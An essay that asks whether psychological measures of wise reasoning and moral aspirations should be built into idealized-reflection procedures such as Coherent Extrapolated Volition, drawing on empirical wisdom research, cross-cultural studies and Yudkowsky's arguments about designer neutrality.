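Humility could lead Caligula to ask whether suffering is worth pursuing at all, but none of his other values gives him a reason to say no. If there is a moral truth independent of what anyone wants, he may be wrong about it, and humility would give him a reason to look for it. Sharon Street, who calls such characters ideally coherent eccentrics, denies that there is any such truth. On her view, what people have reason to do depends on their own values, so this Caligula would have good reason to torture people.

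Derek Parfit describes another of these eccentrics, a man who cares about his own future pain in the ordinary way unless it will fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache next Wednesday, although when Tuesday comes he will mind the agony as much as anyone would. Wise reasoning offers him more than it offers Caligula, because it directs his attention to how his choice will look to him on Tuesday. But he already knows how it will look, and the habit of considering it can't make him care.

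A designer is unlikely to meet anyone much like either character. Someone who enjoys cruelty usually also loves a few people, wants respect or feels occasional shame, and reflection can work on those attitudes. The swindler who wants to cheat Tom out of the farm is more realistic. Lees and Young suggest that people who are high in perspectival metacognition but low in moral aspirations may be "Machiavellian-like social manipulators". Such a man asks how the sale looks to Tom, doubts his first impression of Tom and changes his story as circumstances change, so teaching him to do these things better would make him better at swindling.

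Kristjánsson and colleagues explain that Aristotle distinguished *deinotes*, the cleverness at achieving one's ends that a swindler can have, from practical wisdom, which also includes good ends. They complain that psychologists have often blurred the distinction.

One reply is that the swindler isn't really humble. Lees and Young cite researchers who treat respect for other people's viewpoints as a core part of intellectual humility, and the swindler doesn't respect Tom's. That definition would exclude him, but only because the researchers have added a moral attitude to it.

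### What moral aspirations add

The Common Wisdom Model does not count Caligula as wise because it also requires moral aspirations. Progress Focused lists three: a balance between one's own interests and other people's, the pursuit of truth rather than dishonesty, and an orientation towards shared humanity.

A requirement to balance interests excludes Caligula if balancing means giving other people's interests some positive weight, but it leaves the amount open. A landlord who counted his tenants' interests at a hundredth of his own would meet the requirement, and most people would still call him selfish. A designer would have to choose a ratio or let the reasoner choose one.

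The pursuit of truth is easier to justify, because false beliefs get in the way of almost any aim. But a person can seek the truth without telling it, like the swindler who works hard to learn the truth about Tom and then lies to him. The contrast with dishonesty suggests that the model requires people to tell the truth as well as seek it. That would exclude the swindler, unless he could cheat Tom using only carefully chosen facts. It wouldn't exclude a Caligula who told his prisoners exactly what he was going to do.

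A person oriented towards shared humanity sees others as fellow human beings whose lives matter as hers does. Of the three aspirations, this one comes closest to ruling out cruelty altogether, since neither Caligula nor the swindler sees his victims this way. But it leaves out animals, and a slaveholder can evade it by denying that his slaves are fully human. It also doesn't bear on the man who ignores Tuesdays, who may treat everybody else very well. Together, the three would exclude many cruel and dishonest people but not harmless eccentrics, which is probably what most designers would want.

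Critics have found the aspirations too vague to do this reliably. Kristjánsson and colleagues quote the model's first author as conceding that its moral grounding is "underspecified". Lees and Young add that the model is unclear about how the aspirations relate to the reasoning. In some passages the two are separate, so a person could have either without the other. In others, moral aspirations motivate good reasoning, or good reasoning is needed to act on them. In their reply to the commentaries, the model's defenders set out to clarify what morality means for wisdom and how the two components are connected.

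Anyone designing a process of idealized reflection needs to know how wise reasoning and moral aspirations are related. If they are separate, requiring wise reasoning would leave cruel people as cruel as before. If people without moral aspirations rarely bother to reason wisely, the requirement would exclude many of them in practice, but a machine that simulated the habits of wise reasoning in everyone would remove that protection. The designer could expect the requirement to make people more moral only if wise reasoning tends to produce moral aspirations. Lees and Young consider this possibility, but the claim they discuss is that wise reasoning is necessary for moral aspirations to develop, and it might not be sufficient.

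### The dilemma

If a designer leaves moral aspirations out of the condition on idealized reflection, Caligula's conclusions can count as authoritative. Including moral aspirations excludes Caligula, but only because the designer has decided in advance that other people's interests matter, which is part of what the extrapolation was supposed to determine.

Building in the aspirations does badly on two of the five tests. It is circular in the same way as requiring an ideal advisor to be benevolent, because someone must already know which interests deserve weight. The main reason for it also seems to be that people who lack the aspirations reach terrible conclusions, which justifies it by its results.

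The designer could require moral aspirations only of people who already want to have them. This would impose no foreign values on anyone, so it would have no effect on Caligula.

Another response is to accept the second option and keep the built-in values few and general. Every condition reflects some view of what matters, since even "knew more" gives priority to what people would want if they weren't mistaken. But a cruel man can see that false beliefs frustrate his own aims, whereas he has no comparable reason to give weight to his victims' interests. Seeking truth is therefore much easier to defend to everyone than the other aspirations are, though unfortunately it also does the least to exclude cruelty.

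### What scholars think wisdom requires

In his 2021 International Wisdom Summit survey, Grossmann asked 135 scholars how wisdom and morality are related. They could answer that one was relevant to the other, a precursor of it, necessary for it, or sufficient for it.

Almost half of the scholars said morality is necessary for wisdom, including more than half of the professors, and about a quarter called morality a precursor. The share who thought wisdom is necessary for morality was about 23 percentage points lower. One in six thought wisdom is sufficient for morality, while hardly anyone thought morality is sufficient for wisdom. Of the 92 scholars who wrote about whether wisdom depends on moral intentions or moral actions, more than half said intentions and somewhat less than half said actions.

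These answers show that specialists disagree. Among respondents who knew the Common Wisdom Model, some complained that it said too little about morality, while others thought morality irrelevant to wisdom. Even a unanimous answer wouldn't resolve the dilemma. If morality is necessary for wisdom, Caligula isn't wise, but he could still reason in every way that psychologists score. Some scholars' claim that wisdom is sufficient for morality is more useful, because if that is true, a designer could require wisdom and get morality as a result. But if those scholars count moral intentions as part of wisdom, the designer would again have to build in the morality first.

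Grossmann suggests another interpretation of their answer, that a wise but self-interested person may cooperate because cheating brings punishment in the long run. Wise people would then behave well without any moral aspirations, as long as other people could punish them.

### Donations in nine countries

Wise reasoning might still favour kindness in practice. Andor, Grossmann and colleagues (2024), in *Wisdom and Prosocial Behavior*, tested this in a preregistered study of 13,500 people in nine European countries. Each participant divided €100 between themselves and atmosfair, a charity that funds projects to reduce greenhouse gas emissions. The researchers carried out the decisions of a randomly chosen 1 per cent, paying the participant's share as a shopping voucher, so everyone had some reason to choose seriously.

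To measure wise reasoning, the researchers asked some participants to recall a difficult conflict in their own lives and rate ten statements from a shortened version of the SWIS. Others rated fifteen similar statements about how they had just decided on the donation. A smaller group did both.

| Measure of wise reasoning | People | Rise in donation for each standard deviation of wise reasoning | Share of remaining variation that it explained |
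|---|---|---|---|
| About a personal conflict | 3,527 | 0.078 standard deviations | 0.6% |
| About the donation itself | 8,004 | 0.128 standard deviations | 1.6% |

Both associations are small. If reasoning and donations followed bell curves, about 52 or 53 of every 100 people who reasoned better than average about their personal conflicts would also give more than average, compared with 50 if the two were unrelated. But gender, age, education and income together explained only 1.0 and 1.3 per cent of the remaining variation in donations in the same two analyses, so wise reasoning predicted donations about as well as these more familiar factors did.

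People who reasoned more wisely also reported more voting, volunteering, blood donation and compliance with pandemic rules. On the personal-conflict measure, these associations ranged from 0.05 standard deviations for voting to 0.20 for pandemic compliance. Nearly all the associations remained after Andor and colleagues adjusted for characteristics such as trust and concern for one's group.

The personal-conflict results are weaker but more persuasive, because participants rated their reasoning about a matter unrelated to the donation. People who had just given €80 to a charity might remember their reasoning about the donation as wiser than it was. Both results are correlational, though, and generosity may explain the reasoning if generous people take more interest in how others see things.

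Andor and colleagues write that wisdom "is not a form of altruism" and that they wouldn't necessarily expect wise people to give more in a simple sharing game without any social context. The explanations they suggest instead all depend on something the person already wants: seeing the bigger picture reminds people that cooperation today can encourage cooperation tomorrow, that they want to live up to their own values, or that a donation has wider benefits.

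*Wisdom to give*, a newer version of the study, reports that the association was strongest among people with more income and education, and among people who included strangers in their sense of who they are. These analyses were exploratory, but they fit the idea that wise reasoning helps people act on concern for others that they already have. They are also somewhat encouraging for a designer, since people in an extrapolation would presumably have far more knowledge and resources than anyone in the sample.

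### Taking time over forty cents

Experiments can come closer to showing what wise reasoning causes. *Wise Deliberation Sustains Cooperation* (Grossmann, Brienza and Bobocel, 2017) reports three experiments with a public goods game. In the version it describes in detail, each of four players receives 40 cents and chooses how much to put into a pot. The researchers double the pot and divide it equally. If all four put in everything, each gets 80 cents. If one player keeps his 40 cents and the others put in all of theirs, he ends up with a dollar and they get 60 cents each. A player who wants only money should therefore contribute nothing.

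In the first experiment, with 634 people, the researchers told some participants to decide within ten seconds, told others to think for at least ten seconds, and gave the rest no instruction about time. Participants also rated how wisely they had reasoned about a personal conflict. Those told to think for longer gave less if they had low scores and slightly more if they had high scores. Neither effect was significant by itself (p = 0.051 and p = 0.177), but the difference between them was (p = 0.019).

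The other two experiments encouraged some participants to take an observer's view. One had them use the third person while deciding, and the other showed either a "bird's-eye view" or a "here and now" phrase in a banner at the top of the survey. People who took longer to decide gave less with the first-person or "here and now" version, but not with the observer's version. Instructing people to wait had no significant direct effect in the third experiment, so the evidence for this pattern comes mostly from differences in how long people chose to think.

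Grossmann and colleagues estimated the effects at 0.17 to 0.44 standard deviations. If two groups differed by that much, 57 to 67 per cent of the more generous group would give more than the other group's average. The participants were online workers playing once for very small sums, so larger stakes might change the result.

According to the researchers, wise reasoners who acted spontaneously were no more generous than anyone else. Wise reasoning seems to have kept deliberation from reducing people's existing generosity. In the third experiment, people who took the observer's view more often mentioned moral concerns or their connection with the other players, and those who did gave more. Taking an observer's view could bring such concerns to mind only in people who already had them.

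### From ordinary people to extrapolated ones

An average can rise even if the people a designer worries about don't improve. Suppose that 90 of 100 people have some sympathy for strangers and 10 have none. If wise reasoning raises the sympathetic people's donations from €40 to €50 each, and lowers the others' from €5 to nothing because they think of better excuses, the average rises from €36.50 to €45. A study of all 100 would correctly find that wise reasoning increases average giving, but that wouldn't show that it makes the other ten kinder.

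Idealization may also remove the circumstances that produced the association. Among ordinary people, seeing the bigger picture often means noticing that neighbours remember favours and punish cheats. If a powerful machine is going to act on a person's wishes, he may no longer need anyone's cooperation, and he would realize this if he saw the bigger picture accurately. The habit of considering the bigger picture, which had led him to give, could then lead him to keep everything.

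The studies also cover only the range of reasoning found among ordinary people, so nobody knows whether a small tendency would grow, level off or reverse in someone who had thought for a thousand years.

The evidence still has some value for an extrapolation. CEV acts on agreement among billions of people, so it doesn't need every person to become kinder. If most people have some sympathy for strangers, and wise reasoning makes them act on it slightly more, the combined result could improve even if Caligula's wish stayed the same. The kindness would come from the sympathy most people already have, which wise reasoning would help them express.

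### Neutrality as a merit

Yudkowsky considered building kindness into the extrapolation procedure and decided against it. He imagined someone biasing the procedure to extrapolate compassion but not hatred, and asked, "whence came your decision that compassion was positive, and hate wasn't?" That decision came from a human mind, so a procedure that extrapolates human minds, including their wish to be better, already takes it into account. The bias is unnecessary if people generally share the designer's judgment. If they don't, the designer is overruling them, and he would object if designers with values he hated did the same.

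He also had a reason to expect compassion to do well without help. When two peoples hate each other, their wishes cancel out, but people who love everyone, like Gandhi, want much the same thing, so their wishes add up. This argument works against Caligula, whose wish billions of people would oppose and few would share. It works less well against a cruelty that most people share and whose victims are few or have no say in the result.

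Suppose that only 20 per cent of people turn out to care about being kind. The other 80 per cent might approve a rule that lets anyone with enough computing power create innocent beings and torture them, because they would lose nothing by it. Yudkowsky called this kind of outcome a real possibility. Requiring the 80 per cent to reason wisely would make them consider how the torture would feel to its victims. Some might then change their minds, but if enough of them understood the suffering and still didn't care, the rule would pass.

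He still refused to write in a bill of rights to prevent this, because he expected to get at least three out of ten rights wrong. He preferred to have a Last Judge, a person who could look at the predicted outcome and either approve it or stop the machine, but couldn't alter the outcome. If the first attempt failed, he was willing to try a different starting point, such as an idealized human being with "an initial push toward altruism". He thought programmers should have about three attempts, because if they kept trying until they liked the result, they would in effect be choosing it themselves.

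## Whether the ideal belongs to some cultures more than others

Yudkowsky didn't want designers to overrule other people's values, but a critic could accuse psychologists who study wisdom of doing just that. Someone at a Canadian university may find it obvious that wise people doubt their own opinions, while people elsewhere may admire a woman who holds to what her elders taught her. If wise reasoning is only a local preference, requiring it of everyone would favour the places where people already share it.

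### Three claims in one word

A critic who calls the ideal parochial could mean that the researchers who described it come from few places, that people elsewhere think of wisdom differently, or that the ideal has no authority over people who reject it.

Where the researchers come from doesn't show whether they were right. A team from one town could describe something that people everywhere recognize, and agreement among researchers from forty countries could result from their training at similar universities. To learn how people elsewhere conceive of wisdom, researchers have to ask them in a way that makes the answers comparable. Whether the ideal has authority over people who reject it depends on whether they have a good reason to think this way, which a survey can't settle. They could have such a reason even if most people disagreed.

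The claim about the researchers is largely true. Their consensus survey drew replies from several continents, but the psychologist Masami Takahashi reports that early research on what people mean by wisdom took place only in the United States and Europe. Later studies included Hispanic Americans, Tibetan Buddhist monks, and Taiwanese and Japanese people. A narrow early sample can still influence how researchers define wisdom much later. Kasuga, Sato and Takahashi point out that the Three-Dimensional Wisdom Scale, which researchers have used in several countries, is based partly on an American study from 1980.

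### Folk conceptions of wisdom

Psychologists call ordinary people's ideas about wisdom folk conceptions. Weststrate and Bluck (2022), in *Folk Conceptions of Wisdom around the World*, describe the usual method of studying them. Researchers draw up a list of words, have people rate or sort them, and look for groups of words that belong together. If the list omits something important, the later steps will not reveal it.

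In *The concept of wisdom*, Takahashi and Bordia (2000) asked American, Australian, Indian and Japanese participants to judge how similar seven words were: "aged", "awakened", "discreet", "experienced", "intuitive", "knowledgeable" and "wise". They then mapped the words so that similar ones lay close together. For the Americans and Australians, "wise" lay near "experienced" and "knowledgeable". For the Indians and Japanese, it lay near "discreet". Takahashi and Bordia concluded that people in the West emphasize thinking, while people in the East emphasize both thinking and feeling. Seven words are weak evidence for such a broad conclusion, because participants could only compare "wise" with the other words on the list. Both groups might have put it closer to "humble" if that word had been included.

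Studies in Taiwan and China found other emphases. Kasuga and colleagues report that in 2001 Shih-ying Yang identified "modesty and unobtrusiveness" as the distinctive feature of Taiwanese ideas of wisdom, and that a 2018 study found a "spirituality of disengagement" in Chinese ideas of wisdom. But modesty may be less distinctive than Yang's finding suggests. Ardelt (2023) describes a 1986 study by Holliday and Chandler in which people's ratings of 79 attributes of wise people formed five groups, including "social unobtrusiveness". Modesty of this kind also differs from intellectual humility, since an unobtrusive person may still be certain of being right.

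People also differ within a culture. Weststrate, Ferrari and Ardelt (2016) studied famous examples of wise people and found practical, philosophical and benevolent types, so two neighbours who both admire wisdom might have different people in mind, such as Socrates and Gandhi. Glück and Bluck (2011) distinguished two views of wisdom within a single Western society, one mainly cognitive and one that combines thinking with feeling. Takahashi and Bordia had drawn much the same contrast between West and East.

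Other traditions put less emphasis on how an individual reasons. *Notes on Wisdom*, a forum essay, describes a view that people develop intelligence on their own but draw wisdom from the proverbs, customs and exemplars that earlier generations assembled. Some southern African philosophers define the virtues by their contribution to *ubuntu*, or humanness, an ideal of active engagement in community life. The biblical Book of Proverbs tells readers to trust God with all their heart and not to rely on their own understanding.

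These traditions overlap with wise reasoning more than they may seem to. Proverbs also warns against being wise in one's own eyes and recommends many counsellors, and Johnson and colleagues include deference to others' expertise among their six strategies. But the traditions and wise reasoning differ over who decides when to defer. Daphne, the cardiologist, adopted her colleague's view after checking that his knowledge fitted the case. Someone who defers to her elders because they are her elders doesn't check this, and might think it disrespectful to do so.

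### The twelve-country study

Rudnev, Barrett and colleagues (2024) made a much broader comparison in *Dimensions of wisdom perception across twelve countries on five continents*, with about 2,700 people in sixteen samples. Despite the title, the samples come from eleven countries: Canada, the United States, Ecuador, Peru, China, India, Japan, South Korea, Morocco, South Africa and Slovakia. The samples from the Americas were university students. The others were more varied and included Meitei speakers in India and Zulu and Sepedi speakers in South Africa. The share of participants who called religion quite or very important in their lives ranged from 22 per cent in North America to 80 per cent in Morocco.

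Participants thought about ten people: a scientist, a doctor, a teacher, a politician, a fair person, a religious person, people aged 12, 45 and 75, and themselves. Each participant compared one of the ten with each of the other nine on 19 characteristics, making up to 171 comparisons. For example, a participant might judge whether the teacher was more or less likely than the scientist to "think logically" when facing a difficult choice with no clear right or wrong answer. Comparing people in pairs reduces a common problem in international surveys, where respondents in some places tend to rate everything higher. After the comparisons, participants rated how wise each person was.

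The researchers found that the characteristics formed two dimensions. Reflective orientation includes thinking before acting, thinking logically and in many ways, recognizing change, controlling emotions, and applying knowledge and experience. Socio-emotional awareness includes caring about others' feelings, attending to one's own emotions and to others' perspectives, and recognizing that one might be wrong. The researchers had expected larger cultural differences, but when they grouped the samples into eight regions, the same two dimensions appeared in all of them.

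Ratings of wisdom correlated with both reflective orientation (0.47) and socio-emotional awareness (0.23). But people who seemed reflective usually seemed aware too, and when two people seemed equally reflective, participants tended to rate the more aware one as less wise. For example, they rated the scientist wiser than the teacher, though they saw the two as about equally reflective and the teacher as more aware. Awareness raised wisdom ratings only for people who seemed very reflective.

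The published coefficients give a rough estimate of how the dimensions combine. If *R* and *S* are a person's distances from the average on reflective orientation and socio-emotional awareness, their predicted wisdom rating differs from the average by 0.51*R* − 0.15*S* + 0.09*RS*. The table sets *R* and *S* to 2 for "high" and −2 for "low".

| | Low socio-emotional awareness | High socio-emotional awareness |
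|---|---|---|
| High reflective orientation | 0.96 | 1.08 |
| Low reflective orientation | −0.36 | −1.68 |

An unreflective but caring person is rated least wise. Rudnev and colleagues suggest that people may admire someone who gives indiscriminately without thinking that person wise. Reflective orientation raised ratings of wisdom in every region. The negative effect of awareness was significant in five regions, but not in North America, South America or Morocco.

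The results support reflectiveness in general more clearly than they support perspectival metacognition. Thinking in many ways and recognizing change belong to the dimension that mattered more, but humility and attention to others' perspectives belong to the other. When the researchers tested all the characteristics together, the strongest predictors of a wisdom rating were thinking logically, thinking in many ways, applying experience and controlling emotions. Of these four, only thinking in many ways closely resembles the habits that psychologists score as wise reasoning.

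### Whether the questions mean the same thing

Comparing countries works only if the questions measure the same thing in each language. "Understanding", for example, can mean grasping information or sympathizing with someone, and a translation may lose one meaning. Yang, Chang and Huang note in *Wisdom as Perfect Intelligence* that people in Taiwan often use the words for intelligence and wisdom interchangeably, so a Taiwanese and a Canadian who describe a wise person may be describing slightly different things. Rudnev's team had experts discuss the difficult terms, then had translators put the translations back into English to look for changes.

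Statistical tests can catch some of the remaining problems. Researchers usually test for three levels of comparability, each stricter than the one before:

1. The same questions group together in each place.
2. Each question is equally closely tied to its group in each place.
3. People who are equally humble, say, give the same average answer to each question wherever they live.

Researchers need the second level to compare relationships, such as whether humble people seem wiser, and the third to compare average scores.

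The paired comparisons allowed Rudnev and colleagues to test only the first two. Their model's comparative fit index, on which higher is better, was 0.922 when the ties could vary between regions and 0.901 when they had to be equal. This fall of 0.021 is larger than the conventional limit of about 0.01. When they let three questions vary, the index fell by 0.010, to 0.912, and they accepted this as partial comparability.

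One of the three exceptions was considering someone else's perspective, which is central to wise reasoning. Chinese participants linked it strongly to socio-emotional awareness and negatively to reflective orientation, while Indian participants linked it to reflective orientation and hardly at all to socio-emotional awareness. The researchers found no meaningful pattern in these differences. The Indian and South African samples stood out on another exception, paying attention to what nature or divinity is telling one. The researchers speculate that nature and divinity matter more in the more traditional communities there.

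Average scores need more caution. Suppose Koreans and Canadians reason equally humbly, but "double-checked whether my opinion might be incorrect" is translated into Korean as "thought about my opinion again", which is easier to agree with. If this raises every Korean answer to that question by one point, the Korean average on a four-question humility scale rises by 0.25 points, and Koreans look humbler than they are. Cronbach's alpha wouldn't reveal the error, because a constant shift leaves it unchanged.

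Existing questionnaires have not always kept the same factor structure in other countries. The Three-Dimensional Wisdom Scale is meant to measure three qualities, but *The function of wisdom dimensions in ego-identity development among Chinese university students* found four factors in the answers of 356 students.

Subject to that caution, comparisons of wise reasoning across cultures don't suggest that its measures simply favor Western habits. In 2012, Grossmann and colleagues found that young and middle-aged Japanese people reasoned more wisely than Americans of the same age. Among older people, the difference was weaker, and it reversed for conflicts between groups. *Southerners Are Wiser Than Northerners Regarding Interpersonal Conflicts in China* compared 487 people from 25 provinces. Its results imply that people from a province that farmed only rice would score about 0.41 points higher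 on the five-point SWIS than people from a province that farmed none. The researchers attribute this difference to the cooperation that rice farming requires.

The Chinese results also show how a high score can reflect something other than wisdom. The regional difference was largest for seeking compromise, at 0.52 points. People with higher scores were also more inclined to reward an honest friend and to be lenient with a dishonest one. All the conflicts they recalled were with friends or colleagues, so the scale may partly measure a wish to keep the peace with people one knows. The researchers suggest that loyalty and wise reasoning might be linked differently in conflicts with strangers.

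### What agreement about wise people leaves open

Even perfectly comparable answers would not show that people agree about how to settle questions of value. A Moroccan shopkeeper and a Slovak engineer may both consider a scientist wise and still disagree about whether a daughter should choose her own husband, and neither would necessarily let the scientist decide.

Agreement can also come from a shared prejudice. Weststrate and Bluck report that when researchers ask people to name a wise person they know, the nominees tend to be highly educated men who are middle-aged or older, whatever the nominator's gender, age or culture. Participants in the twelve-country study rated women as slightly less reflective than men. If wide agreement were enough to give an ideal authority, these results would support preferring old men's judgments.

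Disagreement doesn't refute an ideal either. In *The Psychology of Wisdom*, Swartwood argues that wisdom can't be whatever a person's culture takes it to be, because a culture may endorse racism or genocide. He also doubts that wise people must all live alike. For example, they might follow the same general principles in different circumstances. Concern about animal suffering might lead a Lakota person to hunt sustainably and lead someone with plenty of plant-based food to give up meat. This allows variety without making every local practice wise, but it doesn't explain why someone who rejects the general principles should accept them.

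### The thin core and a devout believer

A defender of the ideal can reply that all cultures share the same components of wisdom and differ only in how much weight they give to each. This reply fits much of the evidence, including cultural differences in emphasis on thinking and feeling.

Even so, differences in weight can change the result of an extrapolation. Suppose Nora thinks about the farm alone and scores 5 for reflectiveness and 2 for awareness. After talking with Tom, she scores 3 and 4. If reflectiveness gets 70 per cent of the weight, her solitary reasoning is better, at 4.1 against 3.3. If awareness gets 70 per cent, her reasoning after the conversation is better, at 3.7 against 2.9. A designer could avoid choosing the weights by setting a minimum for each component, provided everyone agrees that reasoning improves with more of each, at least up to the minimum.

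Leah, a devout woman, believes that God has forbidden work on the Sabbath and that doubting a revealed duty is a fault. Her brother's shop is failing, and he asks her to work there on Saturdays. Leah asks him how bad things are, recognizes that the shop may close, and looks for other ways to help. She consults a rabbi because she isn't sure whether answering the telephone counts as work. She would score well on most measures of wise reasoning, but she won't consider whether the duty exists.

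Leah thinks a little more doubt about the duty would make her reasoning worse, so on this question she gives doubt a negative weight. Giving humility even a small positive weight doesn't capture her view, because more doubt would then make her reasoning slightly better.

The twelve-country study doesn't help here, because participants judged how people would act when there is no clear right or wrong answer. Leah would say her case has a clear right answer. She may admire people who consider many possibilities when choosing a career, but think it wrong to do the same with a commandment.

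A defender could say that Leah values humility but limits its scope. She does, but then the shared core is humility about everything except what a person holds sacred, and many of the deepest disagreements are about sacred things. A more flexible reply, based on *Navigating the unknown*, is that each culture supplies its own strategies and perspectival metacognition regulates their use. This works for proverbs, since nobody thinks "look before you leap" applies to every case. But Leah doesn't regard a commandment as one strategy among several, and letting her own judgment decide whether to use it would concede the point in dispute.

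The account of humility as owning one's limitations is easier for Leah to satisfy. She can say that she trusts revelation precisely because her own mind is limited, and she can admit that she may have misunderstood what the duty requires. If that is enough, she meets the condition without doubting the duty itself. The drawback is that a slaveholder who believed that scripture permitted slavery could meet it in the same way, by doubting only his reading of the details.

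To require more of Leah, a designer needs a reason that she could recognize. The best candidate starts from her belief that many followers of other religions are sincerely certain of revelations that never took place. By her own standards, then, certainty of this kind is often mistaken. This argument doesn't depend on the designer disliking her conclusion about the Sabbath. It gives her a reason to ask how her case differs from theirs, but it doesn't show that she must become less certain, since she may find a difference that satisfies her. Elga's Ann kept her opinion about abortion on similar grounds.

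More knowledge might make the demand for doubt unnecessary. If the AI could establish that God gave the command, Leah's certainty would be justified, and if it could establish that God didn't, learning this would correct her, as learning the diamond's location corrects Fred. The demand would matter most if nobody could establish either, but then the designers couldn't show Leah that her certainty was a mistake. She would have reason to complain that they had treated her faith as a fault in her reasoning because they didn't share it.

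## Writing wise reasoning into an extrapolation procedure

Yudkowsky raised a version of Leah's complaint in 2004. A reader had suggested that the machine might do better to follow a rare individual's vision, if most people would come to share it once they were wise enough. Yudkowsky asked how the machine would know what "wiser" meant. A designer who wants to add wise reasoning to an extrapolation procedure must address two objections in his reply, one about circularity and one about power.

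### Circularity and power

The circularity objection runs roughly as follows:

1. To make people wiser, the machine needs a definition of wisdom.
2. It can find one only in people's judgments about what is wise.
3. Those judgments may be poor, so it would be better to use the definition that wiser people would choose.
4. But the machine can't tell who is wiser until it has a definition.
5. So the machine must begin with some improvement other than wisdom.

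Yudkowsky illustrated the point with an invented word: nobody can ask "what definition of flongy you would choose if you were flongier". But he allowed a designer to ask how people would define wisdom if they knew more and thought faster. The designer could then ask what definition those wiser people would choose, and repeat the process until the answers settled, tracking how far the answers had moved from people's present selves.

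This is a good argument against a procedure that leaves "wise" undefined. It doesn't affect a designer who takes a definition from psychologists, because nobody has to be wise to interpret a rule such as "name one way in which you might be wrong". But the objection about power still applies to that designer. Yudkowsky held that programmers deserve no more influence over the future than anyone else. Criteria of wisdom favour some people's wishes over others', so programmers who use their own criteria to pick leaders are "taking over the world by proxy". He asked his readers to imagine programmers from al-Qaeda telling the machine to extrapolate the men they considered wise.

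He objected to a machine that selects leaders or gives wiser people's wishes more weight, not to wise reasoning in general. He thought such a machine came close to disenfranchising everyone else. A condition that makes everybody reason more wisely gives nobody extra votes, though it can still favour some conclusions. Leah would keep her vote, for example, but she might doubt the Sabbath when she casts it.

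### Whether "thought faster" escapes

The older clauses are also criteria that a programmer wrote. Because "thought faster" also covers thinking smarter, a designer has to decide which changes make a mind smarter, and can't settle this by asking the smarter mind. The circularity objection therefore applies to "smarter" as well as to "wiser". It doesn't apply to speed, which a clock can measure, and it hardly applies to knowledge of ordinary facts.

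Knowledge can also change what people want, as it did for readers of the egoist novel. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, a post on LessWrong, describes a hunter who wants to become chief of his tribe. With a different upbringing he might have been a vegetarian mathematician, but it doesn't follow that he wanted to do mathematics all along. The post also describes a person who cooperates in games where cheating pays, until he studies game theory and starts to cheat. One reader replied that this person has merely confused himself, since game theory should change his mind only if it shows him a better way to get what he already wants. That seems right about the game theory student, but the hunter's aims would have changed along with his knowledge.

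Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, make a similar criticism of economists and philosophers who try to correct for the effects of ignorance or addiction on people's preferences. The paper argues that what counts as full information depends on a view about what is good for people, which their preferences don't supply.

So the objection about power applies to every clause to some degree, and Yudkowsky accepted that "the decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision". We can compare the clauses using one of his thought experiments, in which al-Qaeda programmers who fear their own mistakes ask what advice they would give an atheist American Jew building the same machine. They would gladly tell him to learn more, because they expect knowledge to lead him to Islam. He would gladly tell them the same, and neither side would mind taking the advice. "Ask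 the people whom your plan affects" might also be acceptable to both. But each side would want only the other to follow the advice "Doubt your deepest convictions".

### Three designs

A designer could replace the old clauses with wise reasoning, add wise reasoning to them, or let people extrapolated under the old clauses decide whether to adopt it.

Under replacement, Fred still asks for the wrong box. The mistake might not last, because CEV's first procedure can rewrite itself, and people humble enough to recognize their ignorance would probably ask to know more. But they would ask only about gaps they had noticed. Fred the hunter-gatherer could hardly ask to learn computer science, since he has never heard of it.

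Yudkowsky gave several general reasons for keeping extra rules out of the first procedure, and most of them count against adding wise reasoning to the old clauses. Extra rules are complicated, they are guesses, and they are means to ends that a decent procedure should be able to derive. They are also often harder to remove than to add. But leaving out wise reasoning can be hard to reverse too, because if very knowledgeable people who are good at making excuses carry out the first rewriting, they may build their excuses into everything that follows.

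Letting extrapolated people decide fits Yudkowsky's own answer best. For some people it would need no new step. If Nora wishes she listened more, then "were more the people we wished we were" already makes her a better listener. But people may settle on different definitions of wisdom. Suppose that Leah, after learning more, defines wisdom as faithfulness to revelation. The machine makes her more faithful, and she still defines it that way. Nora at first defines wisdom as readiness to doubt. Once the machine has made her readier to doubt, she doubts that doubt is so important and settles on a mixture of doubt and resolve. Both definitions are now stable, but this shows only that each woman approves of what she has become.

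The machine would then have to choose between their definitions. Yudkowsky thought that only a majority of extrapolated wishes could decide how the first procedure should judge wisdom. If 60 per cent favoured doubt, the majority rather than the programmers would impose it on Leah, and she might not think that much better. Using each person's own definition would protect her, but it would protect a fanatic equally well.

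A mixture of designs is easier to defend than any single design. The programmers could write in the few habits that people with opposed values would accept from one another, such as consulting those affected, and let people decide later about the more contested ones. The programmers would still have some influence, because they would have to judge which habits were contested.

### A draft condition

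The following invented draft shows how much a designer would have to specify. The old clauses still apply, and a person's conclusion counts only if the person meets all six requirements while reaching it.

| The person must | What remains undefined |
|---|---|
| 1. Name a specific way in which their view could be wrong | Whether this covers beliefs they hold sacred |
| 2. Find out how the matter looks to those it affects, by asking them where possible | Who counts as affected, and what to do about animals, the dead and future people |
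| 3. Identify the main unknowns and at least two ways events could go | Which moral questions are open |
| 4. Consider what each affected party has at stake, and give a reason for how much it counts | How much each stake should count |
| 5. Be ready to conclude differently if the facts they rely on were different | Which facts the machine should vary, and how far |
| 6. Do all this in circumstances that the designers chose beforehand | Which circumstances, and how many sets of them |

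The draft leaves out the search for compromise and moral aspirations, because both would build in part of the answer.

Fred plans to murder Steve and says he has to stop Steve from hurting people. Under the draft's fifth requirement, the machine runs Fred's reflection again in a world where Steve has never hurt anyone. If Fred still wants to kill him, the plan doesn't count. Unlike Yudkowsky's formula, the draft can exclude the murder without relying on Fred's hope of being free of hatred.

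But suppose Fred says openly that he wants Steve dead because he hates him. The fifth requirement no longer rules him out, because he isn't relying on a false claim about Steve. He can meet the fourth by acknowledging that Steve would lose his life and explaining that he doesn't care. The draft therefore permits Fred's reasoning as long as he is candid about his motive.

### Filtering a hundred reflections

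The draft also doesn't specify what to do with a reflection that fails the wise-reasoning filter. The simplest rule is to discard it. Suppose a machine runs 100 simulated reflections on the riverside village, and 55 endorse a policy of moving the families with children and letting the older residents stay. If 40 reflections pass the filter and 32 of those endorse the policy, discarding the rest raises support from 55 to 80 per cent, and the machine may then treat a divided opinion as agreement.

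The filter kept 32 of the 55 endorsing reflections (58 per cent) and 8 of the 45 opposing ones (18 per cent). The difference is unlikely to be chance, because a random selection of 40 reflections would usually include between 17 and 27 endorsements. Perhaps the opposing reflections more often contained a mistake, such as forgetting that the wall might fail. Or perhaps the filter awarded points for seeking compromise, which favoured endorsements because the policy is a compromise. Only the first explanation would justify the rise in support from 55 to 80 per cent, and these percentages are not enough to tell which explanation is correct.

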